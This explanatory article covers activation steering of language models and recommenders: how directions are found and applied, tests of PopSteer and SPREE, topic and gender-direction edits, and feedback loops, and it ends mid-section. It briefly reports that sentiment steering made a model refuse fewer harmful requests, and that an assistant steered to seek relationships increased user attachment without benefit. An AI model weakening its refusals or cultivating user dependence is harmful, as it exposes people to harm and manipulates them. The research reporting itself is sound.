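# Can steering a model's internal representations change its effects on society?

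## What does it mean to steer a model, and what counts as an effect on society?

Steering means changing an AI model's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers have steered assistants (language models that converse with users) to be more truthful, more flattering or warmer. They have also steered recommenders, the systems that rank films, songs or posts for each user, to favour less popular items. In most of this work, researchers check only the output, such as whether a reply was warmer or a list held more obscure songs.

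Such an edit might have effects across a population, such as changing which musicians find an audience or what an assistant's users believe and feel, but a test of the model alone cannot show whether it does.

### Activations and directions

Both systems are neural networks, which compute in stages called layers. What a layer does depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training and kept the same for every user. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, worked with Llama 2-7B-Chat, a language model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. Recommenders can be far smaller. Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, steered one with three layers and 64 numbers per activation.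 This recommender condenses the sequence of items a user has chosen into a single activation that represents the user, then scores every item in the catalogue by how well the item's own 64 numbers match that activation. Editing the activation can therefore change the scores of the whole catalogue.

An activation with 64 numbers is a point in a space of 64 dimensions. A direction is a line in that space along which some concept, such as popularity or party, increases one way and decreases the other. The standard example comes from older work on single words, where subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts generally work like this. Braun separates a weak version (some concepts are roughly directions) from a strong one (nearly all are), and judges the strong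 version "almost certainly false" for today's language models. The weak version is enough for steering to work some of the time. Directions also overlap, so steering one concept can change others. In one case Braun cites, steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

The commonest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Take two contrasting sets of inputs, run the model on both, and record the activations:

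v = (mean activation on set A) − (mean activation on set B)

One of Braun's inputs is a question about whether the model would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The model processes the question once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one. Averaging the difference between the two activations over 250 such questions gives a direction for short-sightedness. Schirmer and colleagues do the same with two sets of invented user histories, one filled with very popular items and the other with niche ones.

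A second way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether activations contain a given piece of information, such as whether a user's history is mainstream or niche. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. It therefore has one weight for each number, and the list of weights can serve as a direction. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, surveyed more than 130 papers and found seven that compared ways of calculating a direction from contrasting inputs. Subtracting averages worked best in six of them, with probe weights probably next. Schirmer and colleagues also used probes to choose where to steer, picking the layer at which popularity was easiest to read off.

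Both methods need someone to name the concept beforehand, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of units, only a few of them active at once, and then rebuilds the original from that list. Each unit corresponds to a direction, and people label it, if they can, by looking at which inputs activate it. Wehner and colleagues point out that there may be no unit for a concept an engineer wants, such as honesty. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to steer a recommender. The autoencoder turns a user's history into a small set of active units, and the recommender is steered by boosting the unit tied to a chosen group of items.

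### The two edits

Write h for the original activation, h′ for the edited one, and v for the steering vector, the list of numbers that moves an activation along the direction. The simplest edit is addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here α is the steering strength. A positive α moves the activation towards the concept, a negative one moves it away, and zero leaves it unchanged. A large α can produce activations unlike any that occurred in training, and the text then degrades.

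Ablation removes from the activation whatever part lies along the direction. With v scaled to length one:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The dot product h·v (multiply matching entries, then add) measures how far h extends along v. For example, if h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then h·v = 2. Addition with α = 3 gives (3.8, 3.4), which extends 5 along v. Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6), which extends 0. Addition shifts h by the same amount for every input, while ablation removes however much of h lies along v, which varies by input.

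The steering strength can differ between users of the same service. Schirmer and colleagues multiply it by an estimate of how far the system's recommendations differ from each user's own preference for popular or obscure items, so steering shifts some users' lists towards popular items and others' away from them.

An operator, meaning whoever runs the model, can apply either edit while the model runs, with a few lines of code that intervene at the chosen layer. The operator can also write it into the weights for good. A typical component of a layer computes Wx + b, where x is its input, W a table of weights and b a fixed list called the bias. Since

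Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv),

adding a constant steering vector is the same as changing the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, start from this identity and treat steering and retraining as members of one family. For ablation the counterpart is to replace W with W − vvᵀW, where vvᵀ is the table that picks out the part along v. The component's weights can then no longer write anything in that direction.

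Whether an edit is permanent or made at runtime affects who can notice it. A permanent edit is included in every copy of the model's file, while a runtime edit leaves the file unchanged and can be applied to some requests but not others. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Weights to Activations* that runtime edits complicate attribution and accountability once a system is in use.

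### A short history

Arithmetic on word vectors, such as king minus man plus woman giving roughly queen, dates from 2013, and image researchers soon used the same approach to make generated faces smile. By 2022, other researchers had found vectors that made a language model produce a chosen sentence, but they had to optimise each vector separately. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which needs no optimisation. In one example, the method subtracts the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love" and adds the result to the model's activations as it writes. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued with a declaration of love. Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced a broader set of techniques as "representation engineering", the name that the survey by Wehner and colleagues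 uses for the field.

### Other ways to change a system

Operators had other ways to change a model's output before steering. Instructions in a prompt change the model's input, and retraining changes its weights by running it on new examples. Re-ranking reorders the model's finished list without changing the model. For example, one method that Schirmer and colleagues tested divides each item's score by a number that grows with the item's popularity. Steering changes the model's internal representations after the input has arrived and before the output exists. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, chose steering over prompts for an experiment on people because they could raise its strength in small steps, like the dose in a drug trial, and because participants could not easily override it by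 instructing the model to behave differently.

Steering may differ less from prompting than it appears to. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) treats both as changes to the same quantity, the log-odds that a model will show a given behaviour. Examples in the prompt add evidence, steering shifts the starting point, and the two effects sum. On this account, the effect of either one depends on how likely the behaviour already was. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a behaviour from about 0.2% to 1.8% of answers if the log-odds started at −6, but from 27% to 73% if they started at −1.

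### From an edit to a population

An effect on society is a change in an aggregate outcome, a quantity measured over a whole population of users or items. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example from automatic playlists, where 80% of all recommendations go to 10% of the artists. If an edit moved that figure, it would count. One altered playlist would not. Four links connect the edit to such an outcome:

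1. The edit changes the activation.
2. The changed activation changes the output, an answer or a ranked list.
3. The output changes a person: what they believe, feel or do.
4. Many such changes alter the aggregate outcome.

With recommenders, part of the effect can be measured from the outputs alone. The spread of recommendations across artists is a sum over outputs, so it can change before any listener reacts. Artists' income, however, depends on listeners playing the music.

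Arithmetic guarantees only the first link. The second has to be tested on the model, and a good result there doesn't show how people would be affected. Schirmer and colleagues, for instance, tested their edited recommender on stored data by hiding each user's most recent choice and checking whether the system could predict it, so no user saw the new recommendation lists.

Experiments with social media feeds show how the third link can fail. They didn't steer a model, but they changed an output and measured the effect on people. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), researchers moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. The users saw more political and more untrustworthy content on both platforms. Bocconi University's *Does X's algorithm push politics right* recounts that turning off Facebook's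 algorithm nevertheless had no measurable effect on political attitudes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that switching X users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed for seven weeks moved their opinions in a conservative direction, but switching them the other way had no comparable effect. So changing a feed may or may not change its readers' opinions, and reversing the change may not reverse its effect.

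Even when a steered model changes people, it may change them in only some respects. Kirk and colleagues steered an assistant to seek a relationship with its users, who grew more attached to it over four weeks but showed no discernible benefit to their psychosocial health.

Researchers measure the fourth link least. Shifts in opposite directions cancel in an average. A recommended list has a fixed number of places, so a song can gain a place only if another loses one. People also talk to each other, so an edit could affect people who never used the system, and a trial that compares individuals would miss that effect.

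A small effect can also matter when a model has many users. If an assistant has 100 million users and an edit raises the share who hold some opinion by a tenth of a percentage point, 100,000 more people hold it. That scale is realistic, since Kirk and colleagues put the combined users of AI companion services in the hundreds of millions. One steering vector applied to every conversation can push all users the same way, whereas most influences on opinion pull different people in different directions. A shift of a tenth of a point could decide a close election, though on most questions nobody would notice it.

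An ordinary trial would not detect a shift in opinion of a tenth of a percentage point. With 1,000 people in each group and a yes-or-no question on which opinion splits about evenly, researchers can reliably detect a difference only if it is roughly six percentage points or more. Detecting a tenth of a point at the usual statistical standards takes about four million people per group. No academic team can recruit that many, but an operator with 100 million users already has enough.

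## Can steering a recommender spread attention across more items?

Recommenders are the easiest place to look for an aggregate effect of steering, because the lists alone show how widely recommendations spread over a catalogue. In tests on stored records of what people watched, rated or reviewed, steering spreads recommendations over more items, usually by a moderate amount and with a small loss of accuracy. Nobody in the tests saw a steered list, so the results show which items a system would recommend, but not what people would then watch or buy.

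### How a history becomes a ranked list

*Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation* (Kang and McAuley, 2018) introduced SASRec, a recommender that predicts a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. *From Insight to Intervention* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2026) presented PopSteer, a steering method built on SASRec to reduce popularity bias, the tendency to favour items that are already popular.

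SASRec learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every item in the catalogue. To make a recommendation, it looks up the embeddings of the user's most recent items, up to 50 in the PopSteer tests, and adds numbers that mark each item's place in the sequence. It then passes the result through layers of self-attention. Each layer replaces an item's numbers with a weighted sum over that item and the ones before it, giving more weight to the items that matter most for the prediction. After the last layer, the numbers at the most recent position, called the user vector, summarise the whole history. SASRec computes this vector from the history each time instead of storing it, so a researcher can invent a user by writing down a list of films.

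The score of an item is the dot product of the user vector and the item's embedding, and the system recommends the items with the highest scores. Take a user vector with two numbers instead of 64, where the first measures a taste for drama and the second measures popularity. The user is (1.0, 0.5), a hit film is (0.6, 0.8) and a niche film is (0.9, −0.3):

hit: 1.0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0

niche: 1.0 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 0.75

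Before the edit, the hit ranks first. Removing the popularity coordinate changes the user's vector to (1.0, 0) and the scores to 0.6 for the hit and 0.9 for the niche film, so the niche film now ranks first. A weaker edit would also reverse the order if it reduced the user's popularity coordinate below about 0.27. If the coordinate stays above that point, the edit changes both scores but not the order. The same edit can therefore reorder one user's list without changing the order of another's.

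### Measuring the spread

Item coverage is the share of the catalogue that appears in users' recommendation lists. Ahmadov and Mansoury count an item only if it appears in at least five lists, which excludes items that turn up once or twice by chance.

The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, measures how unevenly the items share the available places. Sort the n items by how many lists they appear in, from fewest to most, and write c₁ to cₙ for the counts:

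G = Σ (2j − n − 1)cⱼ / (n Σ cⱼ)

The index is 0 if every item gets equal exposure, and approaches 1 in a large catalogue if one item takes every place.

Suppose four songs share ten places, with counts of (8, 2, 0, 0). Two of the four songs appear at least once, so coverage is 50%. To find the Gini index, we sort the counts as 0, 0, 2 and 8, multiply them by −3, −1, 1 and 3, and add the results to get 26. Dividing by 4 × 10 gives 0.65. If steering changes the counts to (4, 3, 2, 1), coverage rises to 100% and the Gini index falls to 10/40, or 0.25. If it changes them to (7, 1, 1, 1) instead, coverage also rises to 100%, but the Gini index falls only to 0.45 because one song has seven of the ten places.

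A system that recommended items at random would do very well on both measures and be useless, so researchers also need to measure accuracy. Schirmer and colleagues ran the usual test, in which the system predicts each user's latest choice, which is hidden from it. A measure called nDCG gives each user a score of 1/log₂(r + 1), where r is the hidden item's rank in the system's list of ten, or 0 if the item is missing, and then averages the scores over users. An item ranked first scores 1, and an item ranked third scores 0.5. Averages are low even for good systems. SASRec gets about 0.12 on films and 0.02 on restaurants.

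This test probably undervalues steering towards obscure items. The hidden item is something the user found without the steered list, often because it was popular. If the steered list includes an obscure film the user would have loved, the test records a miss, just as it would for a film the user would have hated.

### How PopSteer works

PopSteer edits SASRec's user vector just before scoring, without changing the model's weights. Ahmadov and Mansoury first train a sparse autoencoder on the vectors of real users. It converts the 64 numbers in each vector into several thousand units, of which only the 36 to 56 most active (depending on the settings) keep their values. Rebuilding the user vector from these units, without any steering, lowers SASRec's accuracy only slightly, from 0.1204 to 0.1202 on films and from 0.0202 to 0.0197 on restaurants.

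The next task is to find units that track popularity. Ahmadov and Mansoury invent 409,600 users whose histories consist of 50 random picks from the most popular 10% of items, and as many again whose picks all come from the least popular 10%. The picks are random so that popularity is the main thing the items in a history have in common. For each unit, they then compare the two groups using Cohen's d, a standard measure of the gap between two averages:

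d = (mean for popular histories − mean for unpopular histories) / s

Here s is the typical spread within a group (the square root of the average of the two variances). If a unit averages 3 for the popular histories and 1 for the unpopular ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, d is 2. Units with a positive d are associated with popular taste, and those with a negative d with niche taste.

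The invented users serve only to find these units. When PopSteer makes recommendations for real users, it lowers the units with a positive d and raises those with a negative d, each by

α × (|d| / largest |d|) × σ,

where σ is how much the unit normally varies. With a steering strength α of 3, a unit whose d is half the largest and whose σ is 0.4 moves by 0.6. The engineer can set one α for popular units and another for niche ones, and can skip units whose d is below a threshold. The autoencoder then keeps the most active units, rebuilds the vector and hands it to SASRec for scoring. Because the shift comes before that selection, a niche unit that had just missed the cut can become active, as Ahmadov, in *Opening the Black Box*, a master's thesis on the method, explains.

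Every user gets the same shifts, whereas SPREE, the method of Schirmer and colleagues, adapts the strength to each user's own taste.

A unit with a large d doesn't necessarily represent popularity itself. Ahmadov gives the example of a unit for action films, which could have a large d simply because action films tend to be popular. Lowering that unit would also push down obscure action films. How well popularity separates from other features seems to depend on the data. Lowering a single unit noticeably evened out exposure on the film dataset, while on the restaurant dataset the effect was spread over many units.

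### What PopSteer achieved

Ahmadov and Mansoury used three public datasets: MovieLens-1M (6,040 users and 3,417 films), BeerAdvocate (10,464 users and 13,907 beers) and Yelp (20,799 users and 16,253 restaurants). They compared PopSteer with five methods that re-rank SASRec's finished list:

- Inverse popularity ranking marks down the scores of popular items.
- FA\*IR guarantees unpopular items a minimum share of places at every point in the list.
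- P-MMF favours whichever group of items has had the least exposure so far.
- DUOR matches the share of popular items to each user's own history.
- PCT does something similar while also aiming at a target for the whole system.

On the film and beer datasets, PopSteer achieved higher coverage and a lower Gini index than every re-ranker at about the same accuracy. On Yelp, inverse popularity ranking and DUOR spread exposure more widely than PopSteer but lost more accuracy. When the loss of accuracy was small, PopSteer still spread exposure more widely than the re-rankers, and at some settings it was about 2.5% more accurate than unsteered SASRec. A platform that strongly prioritized wide exposure might reasonably prefer one of those two re-rankers on data like Yelp's.

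Ahmadov attributes PopSteer's advantage to the fact that re-rankers can only promote items the model has already shortlisted. Most of the re-rankers in these tests worked from the 250 items that SASRec scored highest, so they could not recommend an obscure film ranked 251st. Steering changes the scores of the whole catalogue before any shortlist is made. It also produced recommendations faster than the re-rankers, and training the autoencoder took less than 45 minutes per dataset.

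Perhaps any disturbance of the user vector would shake some obscure items loose. To check, Ahmadov and Mansoury ran two controls. One added random noise to the same units that PopSteer steers. The other made PopSteer's adjustments to randomly chosen units. They tuned PopSteer and the noise so that accuracy fell by no more than 10% from SASRec's. With a threshold of 0.5 on the size of d, the results were:

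| Dataset | Measure | PopSteer | Random noise | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Coverage | 57.1% | 47.3% | 47.5% |
| | Gini index | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| BeerAdvocate | Coverage | 30.0% | 22.7% | 24.3% |
| | Gini index | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Yelp | Coverage | 35.8% | 33.9% | 33.8% |
| | Gini index | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

On MovieLens-1M, PopSteer put about 330 more films in at least five lists than the controls did. Five is a low bar, since an equal split would put each film in about 18 lists, but more than half of the films miss it under both controls. On Yelp, the gain in coverage is only about two percentage points, and it disappears at the strictest threshold, 1.5, where randomly chosen units gave 34.5% coverage and PopSteer gave 34.1%. Ahmadov and Mansoury's claim that PopSteer beats the controls consistently across all datasets is therefore a little too strong.

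*Opening the Black Box* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2025), a short paper with the same title as the thesis, tests an earlier version of the method. It allows a cleaner comparison because it reports accuracy for both steering and noise. Steering all 4,096 units of an autoencoder on MovieLens-1M lowered the Gini index from 0.749 to 0.668 and accuracy from 0.1166 to 0.1106. Adding noise to the same units reduced accuracy almost as much, to 0.1110, but lowered the Gini index only to 0.739. On a music dataset from Last.fm, steering lowered the index from 0.586 to 0.483, while noise left it roughly unchanged. So the choice of direction matters, at least on these two datasets.

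PopSteer also doesn't appear to pick the extra niche items at random. When the hidden choice was an unpopular item, the steered system tended to find it more accurately than before, which random additions should not have achieved. Accuracy on popular items dropped somewhat.

The method struggled in another experiment in Ahmadov's thesis, which used records from Steam, a video game store where a few huge hits dominate. Steering raised coverage to 5.1%, more than double the controls' 2.4%, but about 95% of the games still appeared in fewer than five lists, and the Gini index stayed above 0.99. Raising the niche units did not improve the Gini index. Ahmadov suggests that the model had seen too few choices of unpopular games to learn much about them. If so, steering has little to amplify, and it may give the least help to the items that most need exposure.

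The other experiment replaced SASRec with LightGCN, a recommender that represents users and items as a network. PopSteer no longer had a consistent lead. On Yelp and BeerAdvocate, DUOR, PCT and inverse popularity ranking all did better when the loss of accuracy was small. Ahmadov mostly attributes this to how the popularity units were found. The search used real users, whose tastes are less extreme than those of invented users. That may be right, but the experiment changed both the recommender and the kind of user, so it can't separate their effects.

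### Steering by topic or viewpoint

Engineers can also steer along other directions to change the mix of subjects or opinions in a list. An early example is *Mitigating the Filter Bubble while Maintaining Relevance* (2022), in which Gao, Shen and colleagues tried to balance the Reddit communities that a system recommends to partisan users.

Their recommender was an autoencoder that compresses everything a user has chosen into a short vector, then expands the vector into a score for every item. To find a political direction, they picked out users who, among political communities, had interacted only with Republican ones or only with Democratic ones. They sampled ten users from each side, trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups' vectors apart, and repeated this to get 100 classifiers. They then averaged the classifiers' weights to get what is called a concept activation vector. This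 is the same idea as using a probe's weights as a direction.

They then removed part of what lay along that direction. With v scaled to length one and z as the user vector:

z′ = z − (1 − λ)(z·v)v

Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 is full ablation, and values in between remove a fraction.

Gao and colleagues measured balance as the harmonic mean of the two sides' shares of a list, 2pq/(p + q). A list with 90% Republican communities and 10% Democratic ones scores 0.18, and an even split scores 0.5. They compared steering with maximal marginal relevance, a re-ranking method that builds a list one item at a time and penalises items similar to those already on it. At any level of accuracy, steering produced more balanced lists. The re-ranker penalises every kind of similarity, so it could vary a list without changing its politics. Gao and colleagues also tried a re-ranker that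 used the political direction, but its accuracy fell below 0.005. Steering had similar success on Yelp, where it mixed vegetarian restaurants into barbecue lovers' lists.

Gao and colleagues plot how the recommended communities shift towards the political centre, but they place each community on the political spectrum using the same direction they steered along, so some shift was almost certain. The harmonic mean is a fairer test because it relies on labels for the communities themselves.

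Full or partial ablation also narrowed the lists, replacing communities at both extremes with ones near the centre. Gao and colleagues therefore offer an alternative that removes the political part of the user vector, adds back a random amount of it in each of ten runs, and averages the resulting scores. This brings in communities from both ends of the spectrum, but accuracy falls faster. "More diverse" could thus mean showing a conservative user more moderate material, or more from both the far left and the far right. Gao and colleagues leave that choice to the system's designers.

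*From Knots to Knobs* replaces the single hand-picked axis with thousands of possible topics. It tests steering on MovieLens-25M, a dataset with about 160,000 users and 41,000 films, using two recommenders, the linear ELSA and the deeper MultVAE. A sparse autoencoder converts the 1,024 numbers that represent each user into 8,192 units, at most 16 of which are active. To label the units, the researchers feed in films one at a time, note which units respond, and match those units with the tags viewers gave the films.

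Steering mixes the user's profile with one chosen unit:

z′ = (1 − α)z + αeⱼ

Here z is the list of active units, scaled to sum to one, and eⱼ is a list with a 1 for the chosen unit and 0 elsewhere. At α = 0.15, the existing profile shrinks to 85% and the chosen unit gets the remaining 15%. One user in the dataset had watched 33 films, and the recommender mostly suggested classic Hollywood, musicals and film noir. Boosting the "love story" unit added *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which fit the user's existing taste. Boosting "David Lynch" added *Mulholland Drive*.

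For a more general test, the researchers found the tag that stood out most in each user's hidden films compared with the visible ones, and steered towards it. With ELSA and mild steering (α = 0.1), the lists contained more of the target topic and stayed relevant. Steering worked much less well with MultVAE. Choosing the unit that best represented a tag failed completely, because many tags led to the same few units, and choosing the unit most specific to a tag worked only partly. The test also favours steering, because it picks the topic using the hidden films that the lists are judged against. This resembles a user choosing the kind of film they want, and an editor guessing for them would probably do worse.

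The labels are also fairly rough. The unit most specific to the tag "fbi" is also the most specific to "anthony hopkins" and "hannibal lecter", so someone who asked for more films about the FBI might get several about Hannibal Lecter. The autoencoder also lowers accuracy before any steering. With 32 active units, ELSA kept between 94% and 97% of its accuracy, depending on how the researchers trained the autoencoder.

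Newer work tests more carefully whether a topic unit does what its label suggests. *The Vocabulary Is Already Here* (2026) edits features of the items in a user's history, such as one for hunting and guns. For each target feature, it also edits three control features that are about as common in users' histories, scaling the edits so that the overall change is the same size. It then compares how often the target feature appears in the recommendations after each edit. This is a harder test than a comparison with random noise, because the controls are also meaningful features.

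Topic steering won't necessarily spread attention across more items. *From Knots to Knobs* considers both users steering their own recommendations and editors steering other people's, and these could have opposite effects on the spread of attention. Users with different interests would probably make their lists less alike. An editor who boosted David Lynch enough to put one of the director's ten feature films on every list would give those ten films about 160,000 places in total. Each list might look more varied to its user, while attention across the whole catalogue became more concentrated, as shown by a higher Gini index. The tests in *From Knots to Knobs* measure relevance and topic for each user, so they would not detect this effect.

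## Who gains when a recommender is steered, and would the effect last?

Steering a recommender away from popular items can spread attention over more of the catalogue but also give many users lists that suit them less. Suppose a music service recommends moderately popular songs to two listeners, one who mostly plays hits and one who mostly plays obscure bands. Pushing both lists towards obscure songs helps the second listener and the bands, but moves the first listener's list further from their taste. When Schirmer and colleagues steered every user's recommendations the same way, the mismatch between lists and tastes more than doubled on two of their four datasets.

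### Steering each user by a different amount

SPREE, the method that Schirmer and colleagues propose, uses the popularity direction they found from invented users. Its steering vector v, scaled to length one, points towards niche items. Uniform steering would add the same multiple of v for everyone. SPREE first estimates how badly the recommendations fit each user:

e = (share of the user's history that is less popular than the median recommended item) − 0.5

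Say the median film on a user's list has 500 ratings. If eight of the ten films in the user's history have fewer than 500, e is 0.3 and the list is too mainstream for that user. If only three do, e is −0.2 and the list is too obscure. The edit is

h′ = h + αêv

where ê is the estimate of e, and α is an overall strength that is the same for everyone. With α = 10, the first user's activation moves 3 units towards niche items and the second user's moves 2 units towards popular ones. A user with an estimate of zero gets no steering.

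A linear regression predicts e from the activation, so the system doesn't have to make a list and compare it with the user's history before steering. On MovieLens-20M, the largest of the datasets, the regression explains 64% of the variation between users. It explains only about a fifth on Foursquare (visits to places in Tokyo) and RateBeer (beer reviews), so some users there probably get a correction of the wrong size or even in the wrong direction.

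The estimate e concerns only the middle of the list. To compare the whole range, Schirmer and colleagues define the popularity calibration error, or PCE. Choose m levels τ₁ to τₘ between 0 and 1. For each level, find the popularity that a share τ of the recommended items fall below, then work out what share τ̂ of the user's history falls below the same point. The error for one user is

PCE = (1/m) Σ (τⱼ − τ̂ⱼ)²

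Suppose a quarter of a user's recommended films have under 100 ratings, half have under 500 and three quarters have under 2,000, while the matching shares of the user's own history are 50%, 80% and 100%. The differences are 0.25, 0.30 and 0.25, and the PCE is about 0.07. A perfect match scores 0. Because the differences are squared, a list that is too mainstream for one user can't cancel out a list that is too obscure for another when Schirmer and colleagues average over users.

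They compared SPREE with uniform steering away from popular items, using the same direction at the same place in the model. For each version, they chose the highest strength that reduced accuracy by no more than 10%. The table shows changes from the unsteered recommender.

| Dataset | PCE, personal steering | PCE, uniform steering | Average popularity, personal | Average popularity, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
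| Foursquare | −4% | +143% | +1% | −22% |
| MovieLens-1M | −16% | +106% | 0% | −7% |
| MovieLens-20M | −9% | −10% | 0% | −1% |
| RateBeer | −9% | higher | +4% | −1% |

The popularity figures are averages of logarithms, so a small percentage change in them can mean a large change in the number of visits. On Foursquare, the 22% drop means that the typical recommended place went from about 106 recorded visits to about 38.

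The percentages are also safer to rely on than the errors they are calculated from. Schirmer and colleagues report a PCE of 0.509 for uniform steering on Foursquare, but their formula cannot give more than 0.35 with eleven evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1. They may have summed the squared differences without dividing by m, which would not change the percentages.

Uniform steering did so badly partly because the unsteered lists were not too mainstream. On every dataset except Foursquare, where the match was already good, SASRec recommended items somewhat less popular than those in users' histories. Typically, about 45% of a user's history was less popular than the median recommended item, compared with 50% for a perfect match. This is compatible with popularity bias across the catalogue. Popular items can fill most of the places on users' lists and still be slightly less common there than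 in users' histories, because users choose many popular items too.

The exception is MovieLens-20M, where uniform steering reduced the error slightly more than SPREE did. Schirmer and colleagues do not explain why. The steering was weak, since average popularity fell by only 1%.

PopSteer, which also pushes all users away from popular items, increased the PCE in the tests. The only competing method that consistently reduced it was a re-ranker that boosts items a user has chosen before. This worked well for places, which people revisit, but reduced accuracy on the other three datasets.

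SPREE and its tests treat a user's history as a record of what the user wants, but histories also reflect advertising, what friends were watching and what earlier recommenders showed. Someone who has heard only hits might love obscure bands, but SPREE would keep recommending hits. Nobody asked the users, so the tests can't show which lists they would have preferred.

### Creators, users and the wider culture

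SPREE left average popularity roughly constant because it gave some users more obscure items and others more popular ones. Schirmer and colleagues call this a "zero-sum adjustment". It improves the fit for users but doesn't give obscure creators more exposure overall. On RateBeer, the 4% increase in the table means the typical recommended beer had about a quarter more reviews than before. Schirmer and colleagues don't report coverage or the Gini index for SPREE, so exposure might have become somewhat more or less evenly spread while the average stayed the same.

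All seven researchers worked at Amazon Music, one of them as an intern. They argue that small creators have little power to demand changes from platforms, but platforms care about their users' experience, so reducing popularity bias for users' sake should also benefit creators. Their own results give this little support, because when users' histories are more mainstream than their recommendations, matching the recommendations to those histories means recommending more hits.

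The creators' complaint is serious because streaming services typically pay by the play, so a musician whom the system rarely recommends earns less. Female artists have historically been underrepresented, and Schirmer and colleagues cite work showing that popularity bias reinforces this. They also list harms to society, such as pushing minority cultures further to the margins. A uniform push towards obscure items addresses these harms by giving many people recommendations they are less likely to want. A public broadcaster might reasonably accept that, but a subscription service would worry about losing customers.

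An operator could avoid part of the conflict by steering recommendations only for users whose lists are too mainstream for them. That should give obscure creators more exposure without making recommendations worse for users who like hits. The gain would be small if few lists are too mainstream, and Schirmer and colleagues did not test this approach.

An operator might also want to promote a particular kind of culture. *From Knots to Knobs* steers one user at a time towards a topic, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) makes the same change for every user by setting a genre's unit to a value between −10 and 10. The genre's share of recommendations rises steadily with the value, from almost nothing to a very large share. Values between −2 and 2 usually reduce accuracy and coverage by less than 10%, but the coverage results suggest that promoting one genre can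 reduce the number of items that get any exposure.

### Removing a gender direction

Operators may also want recommendations not to depend on a user's gender. But in one set of experiments, ablating a gender direction made the recommendations depend more on gender.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, introduced FairGap, a benchmark for language models that recommend books, films or games. Each prompt lists things a user has liked and asks for ten recommendations. Lu and colleagues run it twice, changing only whether it says "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man". FairGap's output shift is how much the two lists differ, with more weight on the top places. A score of 0 means the lists are identical, and a score near 1 means they have almost nothing in common. Its internal shift is one minus the cosine similarity between the model's activations for the two prompts,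 averaged over several layers.

They found a gender direction by subtracting the average for one prompt from the average for the other. They then ablated that direction while the model was reading the prompt, in the five layers where the averages differed most.

| Model and dataset | Internal shift, before and after | Output shift, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.0032 → 0.0019 | 0.381 → 0.588 |
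| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.0068 → 0.0009 | 0.400 → 0.499 |
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 → 0.0001 | 0.359 → 0.764 |

The activations became more alike in all three cases, but the lists became less alike. The output shift more than doubled for the larger model.

Lu and colleagues suggest that ablation "may redistribute, rather than resolve" the model's sensitivity to gender. Information about gender could still reach the output through other layers or directions. The edit might also have disrupted the model more generally, so that any small difference between two prompts led to different lists. Ablating a random direction would have helped distinguish these explanations, much as Ahmadov and Mansoury's controls did for popularity, but Lu and colleagues report no such test. They also don't report whether the steered lists still matched users' tastes.

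So the experiment is good evidence that removing a direction doesn't necessarily remove a disparity, but weaker evidence that the disparity moved elsewhere. The output shift also doesn't show who loses, because two completely different lists can be equally good.

Lu and colleagues recommend rewording the prompt instead of steering, but they list an improvement of only 5% to 6% for rewording. In three of the six conditions, they estimated that improvement rather than measuring it. Their case against this kind of ablation is therefore stronger than their case for rewording.

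### Feedback loops

All the tests so far examine a recommender at one moment. In use, a recommender learns from people's choices, which depend partly on what it recommended before. Researchers call this a feedback loop.

Suppose two songs have 60 and 40 plays. The system gives the leading song 75% of the recommendations, and listeners play whatever is recommended. After 100 more plays, the leader has 135 of 200, or 67.5%. Retraining on these plays could make the system favour the leader even more. If steering had split the recommendations evenly, the leader would have 110 of 200, or 55%. Part of the benefit might last after the steering stopped, because the next version of the system would be trained on more balanced data.

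Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, simulated this process for 50 rounds. In each round, they retrained the recommenders and gave every simulated user a list of 30 items. The user picked one at random and rated it, usually at around four stars out of five, and the rating was added to the data for the next round. They tested eight personalised recommenders and one that recommends the most popular items, on four datasets of films, music and product reviews.

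Almost every recommender concentrated attention on fewer items over time, even though the simulated users had no preference for popular ones. On the Epinions product review data, the average popularity of recommended items rose much faster than the increase of about one rating per round that random recommendations would have produced.

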